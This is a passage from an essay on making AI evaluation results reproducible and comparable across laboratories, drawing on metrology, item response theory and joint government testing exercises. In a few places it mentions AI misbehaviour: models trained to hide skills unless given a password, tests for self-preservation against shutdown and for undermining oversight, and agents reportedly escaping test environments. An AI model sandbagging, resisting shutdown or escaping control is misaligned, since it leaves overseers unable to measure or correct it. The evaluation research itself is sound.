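"Evals" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, where it covers almost any test of a model. The shares are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Burden and colleagues chose papers partly for variety and counted some in more than one style. They also warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented.

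Burden and colleagues call the six styles paradigms, and they complain that researchers work in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's contributions. The field they describe resembles optics before Newton in this respect, but most of the styles ask different questions, whereas Kuhn's schools gave incompatible answers to the same one. Researchers who show that a model fixes more bugs than any other don't disagree with those who show that it is easy to misuse.

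Burden and colleagues match each style of evaluation to a different purpose. A company that makes self-driving cars needs guarantees about failures, while a company that makes an app for recognising pets can probably rely on a benchmark. The big AI developers already combine benchmarks with safety evals. Some papers also combine styles, such as one that used language models to write large sets of standard questions about unsafe behaviour. Other combinations are fairly uncommon, so researchers who use different styles divide the work but don't exchange much.

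Benchmarking and the construct-oriented style are somewhat at odds. Suppose two models both score 60% on the date tasks. One solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and the other solves some of each. They are equal on a leaderboard, but a construct-oriented researcher would say that they have different abilities and that the average hides this. Researchers in the two styles disagree about what a score means, and a common harness won't settle this. But if the harness saves the result for each task, both can analyse the same data.

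A shared harness would help less with the other styles. People who study real-world impact need human participants and a realistic workplace, which software can't supply. A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing models, but a red team is trying to provoke failures, so it also has to try attacks that aren't in the harness.

### What instruments can unify

With shared instruments, researchers who are already asking the same question could agree on what counts as a trial, a pass and a complete record, and they wouldn't have to explain their methods from scratch in every report. They could also settle some arguments by testing. For example, nobody could say whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 led on ARC-AGI-3 because the scores came from different games and harnesses. Running both models on the same games in the same two harnesses would answer most of that question, although people might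 still disagree about which harness was fairer.

People's judgements about what the results mean would be harder to unify. Kuhn thought scientists could share a value and apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistencies in early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary research to remove them. Similarly, two evaluators could accept that a model's attack succeeds in 5% of attempts, agree on the error bar, and disagree about whether the company should release the model.

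A more unified field could also be harder for outsiders to follow. Kuhn observes that once the members of a field share a paradigm, they stop writing books for general readers and write short papers for each other. Electrical research, for example, already needed translation for the layman before the end of the eighteenth century. Expert evaluators could agree closely in a format that few journalists or legislators could read. That would satisfy the condition that independent results agree, but outsiders would have more trouble finding mistakes.

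Evaluators should not agree on everything, however. Kuhn thought that science benefits when scientists judge differently which problems are serious. Some have to treat an odd result as a crisis for a bad theory to be replaced, but they would get nothing done if they all treated every odd result that way. Evaluators probably benefit from similar differences over harnesses. OpenAI ran the ARC-AGI-3 games with other settings and showed how much the official harness had been holding its model back. If everyone had used only that harness, every laboratory could have reproduced the low score, and the effect of discarding the model's reasoning might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Developers should therefore report results from a common harness and keep experimenting with their own.

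## How can scores from different developers be calibrated?

If developers report results from a common harness but also keep using their own harnesses, readers still need to know how one company's scores relate to another's. Chemists face a similar problem when two laboratories get different answers for the alcohol content of the same wine, and they use an interlaboratory comparison to find out why. Several laboratories measure identical samples, and a statistician works out how much of the spread comes from random variation within each laboratory and how much from differences between laboratories.

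### One sample, many laboratories

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), the first part of ISO 5725, lists five factors that can change a measurement: the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the environment and the time between measurements. It defines the repeatability standard deviation, s_r, as the spread of results when all five stay the same, and the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, as the spread when all five vary. In an AI evaluation, the equipment would include the harness and the servers that run the model.

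Neither number measures trueness, which the standard defines separately as how closely the average result agrees with an accepted reference value.

Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies*, describes how chemists run such a comparison. Every laboratory follows the same written method, preferably without knowing which samples are duplicates. Horwitz asks for at least eight laboratories, with five as the absolute minimum, and normally at least five different materials. For each material, the variance then splits into two parts:

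s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_L is the spread between laboratories that remains after subtracting the random variation within them.

Suppose five laboratories each run the same frozen open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download) three times on the date benchmark. Their mean scores are 52, 54, 53, 61 and 55, and repeated runs within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point.

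1. The average of the five means is 55, and their variance is (9 + 1 + 4 + 36 + 0) / 4 = 12.5.
2. Some of that is luck, because each mean comes from only three runs. Luck contributes 1² / 3 ≈ 0.33, so s_L² ≈ 12.17.
3. Adding back the variance of a single run gives s_R² ≈ 12.17 + 1 = 13.17, so s_R ≈ 3.6 points.

The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 95% of differences are within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The reproducibility limit is therefore 1.96 × √2 × 3.6 ≈ 10 points. OIV's *Validation protocol of analytical methods* (2000), the version of the procedure for wine laboratories, interprets this limit to mean that single results from two laboratories should differ by no more than this amount 95% of the time.

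Suppose one developer reports 60% for its new model and a rival reports 55%. If the developers differ as much as these five laboratories do, two equally good models would score at least 5 points apart about a third of the time, so a self-reported 5-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

Averaging three runs per developer would lower the limit only from 10.2 to 9.9 points, because averaging reduces the variation within a laboratory and nearly all of the variation here is between laboratories. Having one laboratory test both models would help much more. The limit for two single runs in the same laboratory is 2.8 points, so a 5-point lead there would be fairly convincing, at least for these tasks and this harness.

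Most of the 10 points come from the fourth laboratory. Without it, s_R would be about 1.5 and the limit about 4.3. The laboratory would still pass the main outlier test in Horwitz's protocol, because its mean is 1.70 standard deviations from the average and the cut-off for five laboratories is about 1.74. Horwitz prefers to ask a laboratory about a suspicious result before relying on a statistical test to remove it. Asking might reveal that the fourth laboratory had a longer time limit.

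An estimate from five laboratories is also rough. If their means follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the means runs from about 2 to 10 points. ISO warns that the 95% level may be quite inaccurate when fewer than 30 laboratories take part, but it still considers the limits useful for judging whether a difference is suspicious.

### Grading the laboratories

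The same data can be used to assess a laboratory instead of a method, which chemists call proficiency testing. An organiser sends out identical samples, each laboratory usually measures them by its own method, and the organiser compares the results with an assigned value. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of ISO/IEC 17043, covers the competence such an organiser needs.

A laboratory's usual grade is its z score:

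z = (x − X) / σ

where x is its result, X is the assigned value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser has chosen for the assessment. According to Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more is unacceptable.

If the assigned value X is 54, the median of the five means, and σ is 3, the fourth laboratory's score is (61 − 54) / 3 ≈ 2.3, which is a warning. With σ = 2 the score would be 3.5, which is unacceptable, and with σ = 4 it would be 1.75, which is fine. The organiser therefore has to decide how much disagreement is tolerable before grading anyone. The assigned value is also uncertain because it comes from only five laboratories, and allowing for that would lower the score of 2.3 to about 2, on the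 border of a warning.

A high z score in AI evaluation also may not be a mistake. A laboratory that finds more alcohol in a wine than it contains has made an error. But if the fourth laboratory got 61% because its harness keeps useful notes between steps, it may have the best estimate of what the model can do, and the other four may have failed to draw out the model's ability. Grading every laboratory by its distance from the median would then encourage the best one to do worse. This problem mostly disappears if the organiser asks everyone to follow one written procedure, because the z score then measures only whether they carried it out in the same way. Studies of elicitation need a different rule, perhaps that a high score is a reason to examine the transcripts.

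### What could serve as a reference model?

An open-weight model is the obvious choice for calibration, because no company can change or withdraw the copies that laboratories already have. Closed models are less dependable. When METR updated its time-horizon estimates in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

The reference would have to include the program that runs the model, its version and the settings, as well as the weights, because the program can change a model's score drastically, as Llama-2-7B's trivia scores showed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, explains that testing an open model involves finding a provider that runs it correctly and reliably.

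A harder problem is that laboratories that agree on a weak model may disagree on a strong one. Suppose one laboratory stops every attempt at the date tasks after an hour and another after four hours. The weak reference model finishes or gets stuck within 20 minutes, so both laboratories report 30%. A much stronger model uses the extra time to solve difficult tasks, so the first laboratory reports 60% and the second 75%. Testing only the reference model would not have revealed this 15-point difference on the model people care about. ISO notes that in ordinary measurement, too, a laboratory's bias can vary with the level of the quantity being measured.

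Even when the bias is real and stable, it isn't obvious how to correct for it. The fourth laboratory scored the reference model 7 points too high, if we accept 54 as the right value. If it reports 80% for a new model, subtracting 7 points gives 73%. But a percentage can't go above 100, so a fixed advantage probably adds fewer points near the top. If the advantage is constant in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the corrected score is 75%. We can't determine which correction is better from one reference model.

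Using several reference models, from weak to strong, would make more sense, just as chemists test several materials. In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models. In his sample of 62 models, none of the 35 open-weight ones had an estimate on METR's current scale, although METR's list of updates includes several that it tested in 2025. An open-weight panel would also lack the strongest models if those were closed. A developer could help fill this gap by keeping an older model available unchanged for a few years.

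OpenAI has asked outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, in addition to any other harness they use, which is a small step towards a common measurement. If several evaluators published these baseline runs for the same model, readers could estimate s_L for that model.

### Linking tests that have no tasks in common

Different developers often report different benchmarks, and a reference model doesn't by itself put them on one scale. Psychologists faced this with school exams and developed item response theory. In its simplest common form, the probability that a person with ability θ answers a question correctly is

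P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability (not the σ in the z score), b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. If θ = b, the chance of success is 50%.

Another paper titled *Position*, on theories of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two questions with a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. One model answers only the first pair correctly, and another answers only the second pair correctly. Both score 50%, but the first gets the higher estimate because its correct answers count for more.

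Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar equation for whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the published scores at once.

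This can compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example, both slopes are 1 and the difficulty of the easy test is set at 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 50% |
| Y | 73% | not tested |
| Z | not tested | 27% |

Since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, X has a capability of 2. X scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Y's 73% on the easy test gives it a capability of 1. Z's 27% puts it one unit below the hard test's difficulty, so its capability is also 1. This comparison between Y and Z depends entirely on X's scores.

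It therefore also depends on how X was tested. Suppose X got 50% on the hard test in a rich harness and would have got 38% in the plain harness used for Z. Using the 38% score, the hard test's difficulty would be about 2.5 and Z's capability about 1.5, so Z would be well ahead of Y. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the results they collected from outside Epoch generally don't come from the same harness for every model.

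The real dataset has far more links than this. It covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802, and it leaves out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. They need such an anchor because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would fit the scores equally well. (The public index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.)

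On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, while the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. That gap equals roughly four months of progress, so small errors from mixed harnesses could change the order at the top without changing the long-term trend much.

The index also compresses everything a model can do into one number, yet its predictions explain about 81% of the variation, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Someone choosing a coding model would therefore do better to look at coding scores than at the index.

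Ho and colleagues use a benchmark's average score because results for individual questions often aren't available. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore give it about twice the weight, even though the models hadn't changed. Public records of individual answers would allow a proper item-level analysis.

Statistical linking doesn't remove the need for a common reference model, either. Suppose we add a term L_j for the advantage that laboratory j's setup gives to any model:

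score = σ(α_b(C_m + L_j − D_b)).

If every developer tests only its own models, we can add 0.3 to a developer's L and subtract 0.3 from the capability of each of its models without changing the predicted scores. More data of this kind therefore can't show whether a developer's scores are high because its models are capable or because the way it tests them raises scores. Testing the same model at several laboratories can separate the two effects, if each laboratory's testing raises or lowers scores by about the same amount for every model.

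### How METR changed its instrument

In January 2026, METR faced a version of the linking problem with its own results. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR wanted to add more long tasks and to replace Vivaria, the evaluation software it built in 2023, with Inspect. Either change could shift the estimates.

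METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the changes to its task suite and gives the old and new time-horizon estimates side by side. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

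To find out how much of this came from the software, METR compared five models on the original tasks in both tools:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The largest change in minutes, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't statistically significant. METR compared each model's success rate task by task to control for task difficulty, and found a significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. A single conversion factor from Vivaria to Inspect therefore wouldn't have been right for every model. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both tools, the differences were very small, and it attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and random noise.

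The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. Costa tested this with the seven models he could compare on both versions. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, although the confidence interval almost includes a plain doubling. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 models scored on both.

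METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty in the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. METR fixed the mistake in March, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones, so the January figures above are slightly out of date. By May, METR had added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length.

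This is a good example of how to change a measuring instrument. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can check the calculation and reproduce the link between the versions, as Costa did. But METR produced both sets of results and keeps some of its tasks private. The comparison shows how METR's new results relate to its old ones, and another laboratory using Inspect might still get different numbers.

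### Is the instrument right?

All these methods can show that scores agree or put them on a common scale. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that scientists have a harder time establishing that an instrument works when they disagree about what it should find.

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. To tell which detectors worked, physicists had to know whether waves that strong were reaching the Earth, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He thought arguments about people's skill and credibility ended the dispute, because the experiments alone couldn't settle it.

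The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin replied in the 1990s that scientists can break the circle by calibrating an instrument on a known case. Weber's critics sent artificial pulses of known energy into their bars, and their method of analysis detected these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might not look like the pulses, so some critics also tried his method on their own data, and still found no waves. Because of a mix-up over time zones, Weber had also reported matching signals in recordings that two detectors had made more than four hours apart. Franklin concluded that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result.

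Franklin is more convincing about this case, but Collins still has a point, because someone has to judge whether the artificial signal is similar enough to the real one.

Capability evaluation is circular in the same way, because we need a good harness to find out what a model can do, and we need to know what a model can do to tell whether a harness is good. Regnault could check thermometers against each other without settling what temperature was, but the same kind of consistency check wouldn't reveal an ability that every harness missed.

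Evaluators know what score some answers should get. A task's reference solution should pass the task's tests, and an empty answer should fail them. Anthropic used the first check when it dropped ProgramBench tasks on which the original program scored badly. These checks calibrate the scorer but not the rest of the harness, because no model has to find the solution.

Evaluators also have an advantage over Weber's critics. If a model really fixes the date bug, and a reviewer finds no cheating in the transcript, then the model can fix it, even if it failed in other harnesses. The regress mainly affects failures, because evaluators can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or the harness limited its performance. A developer that wants to call a model safe because it *can't* do something dangerous is relying on such a failure.

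For failures, a useful known case would be a model trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators don't get the password, but the trainer knows the skill is there, so the test has a right answer. If a laboratory's usual methods can't bring out the hidden skill, its other negative results deserve less trust. Success would be weaker evidence, for the reason Collins gave: a skill hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one nobody knows the model has.

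## What happened when several organisations tested the same models?

Comparing laboratories requires several of them to test the same model, and governments have done most of this work so far. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had begun a pilot exercise the month before.

### Three institutes test Llama

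The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot. All three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two English benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Only the US institute ran a third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. The network knew these benchmarks were probably too easy for strong models, but used them because it wanted to learn how to test jointly rather than find out anything new about Llama.

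On GSM8K, each institute put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first results still differed by more than 5 points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer in different ways, and they allowed the model different amounts of text. For example, if a model ends with "so 18 eggs earn her $36", a program that takes the first number will read 18 and mark the correct answer wrong. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

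| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% | four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

After the debugging, the UK's GSM8K score was still 1.6 points below the US score, slightly more than chance alone seems likely to explain. Singapore didn't state an error for its score. The network doesn't define its ± figures, but they match the standard errors you'd expect on a test the size of GSM8K, which has about 1,300 questions. If they are standard errors, the standard error of the difference between the UK and US scores is √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 points, half the actual difference. The true error is probably smaller, because both teams asked the same questions. The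 British team apparently used different worked examples, which might explain its lower score.

The teams also knew each other's scores while they were looking for mistakes. People in that position tend to search hard when the scores disagree and stop when they agree, so a mistake that all three teams had made could easily have gone unnoticed. The network suggests pre-registration, where testers write down their methods before they have any results.

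On SQuAD 2.0 the teams prompted the model differently on purpose. The benchmark's F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "France" and the model writes "in France", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67.

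The US score was 9.4 points above the UK score, almost 19 times the standard error of the difference. The stated errors were too small for this comparison because they include variation from which questions are in the test but not from the choice of prompt. A reader who saw only "82.7 ± 0.3" would be far too confident about what another laboratory would get.

The US team had put extra time into improving its prompts. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats uneven tuning as an open problem, since testers have limited time to tune their setup for each model, and unequal effort makes models harder to compare. It also warns that tuning and testing on the same tasks can overstate a model's ability, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. In the pilot, the network dealt with uneven tuning by reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies. I think that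 was right, because "73 to 83, depending on the prompt" describes Llama better than any of the three scores alone.

### Ten languages

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the second exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes took 699 English prompts on topics such as privacy violations, violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and translated most of them into nine other languages. The exercise tested the models' behaviour, specifically whether they would respond safely.

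Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other institutes judged the answers in languages their staff knew. Safeguards were slightly weaker overall in languages other than English, though every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Some of that gap may come from the annotators, since different teams judged different languages. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few annotators to check one another's judgments.

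Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves. They kept Singapore's settings but used slightly different computing environments, to see whether that affected the results. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese ones twice. Vij and colleagues call these repeat runs sufficiently consistent, but that is hard to assess without a threshold for how close the results had to be.

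### Agents with tools

The third exercise moved on to AI agents. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026).

One half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two language models graded the agents' work, and so did people. One model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both models classified the request as harmless. If a model disagreed with people on 15%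 of tasks, always in the lenient direction, a laboratory using that model as its grader and a laboratory using people could report pass rates 15 points apart for the same agent behaviour.

Even the scores people gave aren't entirely consistent. The report's chapter on Farsi gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the chapter on French gives it as 60%. Perhaps the two teams used different versions of the annotations.

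The cybersecurity half is closer to a real comparison of laboratories. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench, which has 40 difficult hacking tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. They agreed on a baseline in Inspect, with the same temperature and tools, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then divided up the experiments, each changing different settings.

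This division saved time, but it makes differences between laboratories hard to see. If one institute ran all the high-temperature tests on unreliable servers, its scores would fall and the analysis would wrongly attribute the drop to temperature. Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model with terms for the benchmark, the AI model, temperature, prompts, tools and token limit, but none for the institute. Publishing each institute's baseline score separately would have given a first estimate of the spread between laboratories, though three laboratories is well short of the eight that chemists ask for. The pilot with Llama therefore remains the network's best evidence on whether capability scores agree between laboratories.

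The exercise was more useful for finding faults in the tests. All 20 attempts at one Intercode task failed. In a transcript the institutes examined, the agent couldn't download a file because the virtual machine couldn't find the web address, although the file opened in a browser. Another task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which ruined 4 of 10 attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues point out that a stronger model could probably have worked around many of them. Still, any laboratory using the same faulty machine would have reproduced the failures.

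Some of the findings may not carry over to stronger models. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, whereas UK AISI has measured large gains from much higher limits on a simulated network. One of the two models often gave up long before the limit, and the other kept repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat the exercise because the report identifies the models only as E and F. Both benchmarks and the software are public, so the names are the main thing missing. The report does contain enough detail for readers to catch a mistake. Its analysis shows that Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F didn't, but its list of key findings swaps the two.

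### What the institutes agree on

The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and its members met in San Diego in 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
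2. They should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results.
3. They should match the setup to the purpose, which could be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. They should check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately.
6. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
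7. They should give estimates of uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

These all seem reasonable, and the network's own exercises show why several of them matter. But the list includes no standard for how closely two laboratories' results should match, which is needed to apply the third condition for a public method. The exercises also didn't meet everything on the list. Singapore's scores in the pilot had no error bars, and one model was identified only as "Model E", so nobody can replicate the test of it.

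Members and companies still disagree about whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise with limited money and staff, and how flexible a standard report should be. They agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models but don't yet know how best to do it. They also haven't decided which information to share, since a full description of a test for a dangerous ability might help someone reproduce that ability. The UK, which coordinates the network in 2026, planned to turn the points of agreement into more detailed guidance.

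### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published their findings on the same day in August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The tests were mostly about behaviour. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists the tendencies Anthropic looked for: flattering the user, reporting wrongdoing, protecting itself from being shut down or replaced, and helping people cause harm. Anthropic also tested one group of capabilities, those a model would need to undermine safety tests and human oversight. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that normally surround their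 models, so the results don't exactly match what an ordinary customer would have encountered.

OpenAI (2025) explains that each company ran its own internal tests on the other's models, and that this helps ensure the models face new and challenging scenarios. That's a good reason for a company to let a rival test its models, because a developer gets used to its own tests and may train its models until they pass, while a rival will probably try something else. But this benefit depends on the companies using different tests, and calibration requires both to run the same test.

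An invented example shows what calibration would have involved. Suppose both companies run one benchmark, following the same written procedure, on one model from each company:

| | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's result | 60% | 54% |
| Anthropic's result | 56% | 58% |

Each company finds that its own model is better. Both companies report the same average score (57%), so neither is more generous overall, but each scores its own model 4 points higher than its rival scores that model. Readers could treat a self-reported lead of 4 points with suspicion. If the companies had used different benchmarks, readers couldn't learn this from the same four numbers, because one benchmark might suit one of the models better.

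In the 2025 exchange, the two companies therefore inspected each other's models. This could show each company faults it had missed, which helps with the fourth condition, but it couldn't show whether they would both get the same score on the same test.

### When an outsider reruns a developer's test

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check this setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

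This check is easy and useful, and other evaluators should copy it. It shows that CAISI was running the model properly, but it doesn't test the quality of CAISI's agent harness, because a model can answer science questions without one. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, CAISI says its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the prompt, harness and token budget. CAISI used a simple agent that comes with Inspect and capped the budget at 500,000 tokens, counted by its own weighting.

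CAISI and DeepSeek reached quite different conclusions. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's scores show where most of the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
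| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

The last three benchmarks aren't in DeepSeek's report. So the two organisations mainly disagreed about what to test, and every score they published could be correct. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in choosing flattering benchmarks. CAISI is part of the US government, and the US competes with China in AI, so it matters that CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results.

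CAISI combined the scores with a method like Epoch's index and gave V4 a rating of 800 ± 28 and Opus 4.6 a rating of 999 ± 27. A gap of 200 points means three times the odds of solving a task, so where Opus has a 50% chance, V4 has about 25%. These margins of error are also too narrow for some purposes, because an equally reasonable choice of subjects could move V4's rating by much more than 28 points. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and hacking and abstract puzzles had only one benchmark each in this evaluation, so those two benchmarks probably account for about two-fifths of V4's rating.

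DeepSeek can't check all of CAISI's results, because PortBench is private and CAISI had promised a fuller description but not published one when it released the results. CAISI also averages ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the benchmark's owner, so their scores on it aren't directly comparable.

In a smaller case, Anthropic's September system card lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis got 60% in its own run. The difference is about one and a half of the benchmark's 66 tasks. Anthropic's standard errors for its own models on this benchmark are around 2 points. If both Astra scores are about that precise, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

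That is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the test is reproducible. The 57.9% may not come from Anthropic's own testing, because Anthropic generally takes its rivals' scores from elsewhere. And the scores are a fair test of agreement only if both runs used the same harness and reasoning effort. If one run had a better harness and the other a higher effort setting, the differences could have cancelled out.

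### Will rivals test each other before release?

In September 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly escaped from their test environments, Elon Musk proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Fladgate, reports his proposal and also that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models.

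OpenAI and Anthropic held talks earlier in the year about stress-testing each other's AI, according to udn's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. That timing doesn't fit the idea that the agreement was a response to Musk. The account relies on one unnamed person. It was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal, and neither would comment.

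The reported terms are also narrower than Musk's proposal. Each company would get access only to models that the other already sells, so they would find problems only after customers had the model. Testing before release depends on the developer's consent, even when a government does it. Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for pre-release testing, the first time this had happened with a major model.

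Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes another term, under which neither company would retain the other's data from the tests. This protects trade secrets, and a company would be foolish to give a rival access to its models without such a term. But if "data" includes the transcripts, the testers would have to delete the records they need to explain their scores. The three institutes in the pilot found out why Singapore's GSM8K score was 6 points too low only because they could read each other's logs.

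## Does a common benchmark stay valid once everyone uses it?

The American, British and Singaporean institutes got scores within 2 points of each other when they tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But a score can be misleading even when laboratories agree on it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions have got into their training data. Contamination is one of the problems a common benchmark can have, and several of them get worse as more people use it.

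### What is the score supposed to show?

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow a tradition in psychological testing that applies the word "valid" to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and not to the test itself. In simplified form, they write

M ∧ A → I,

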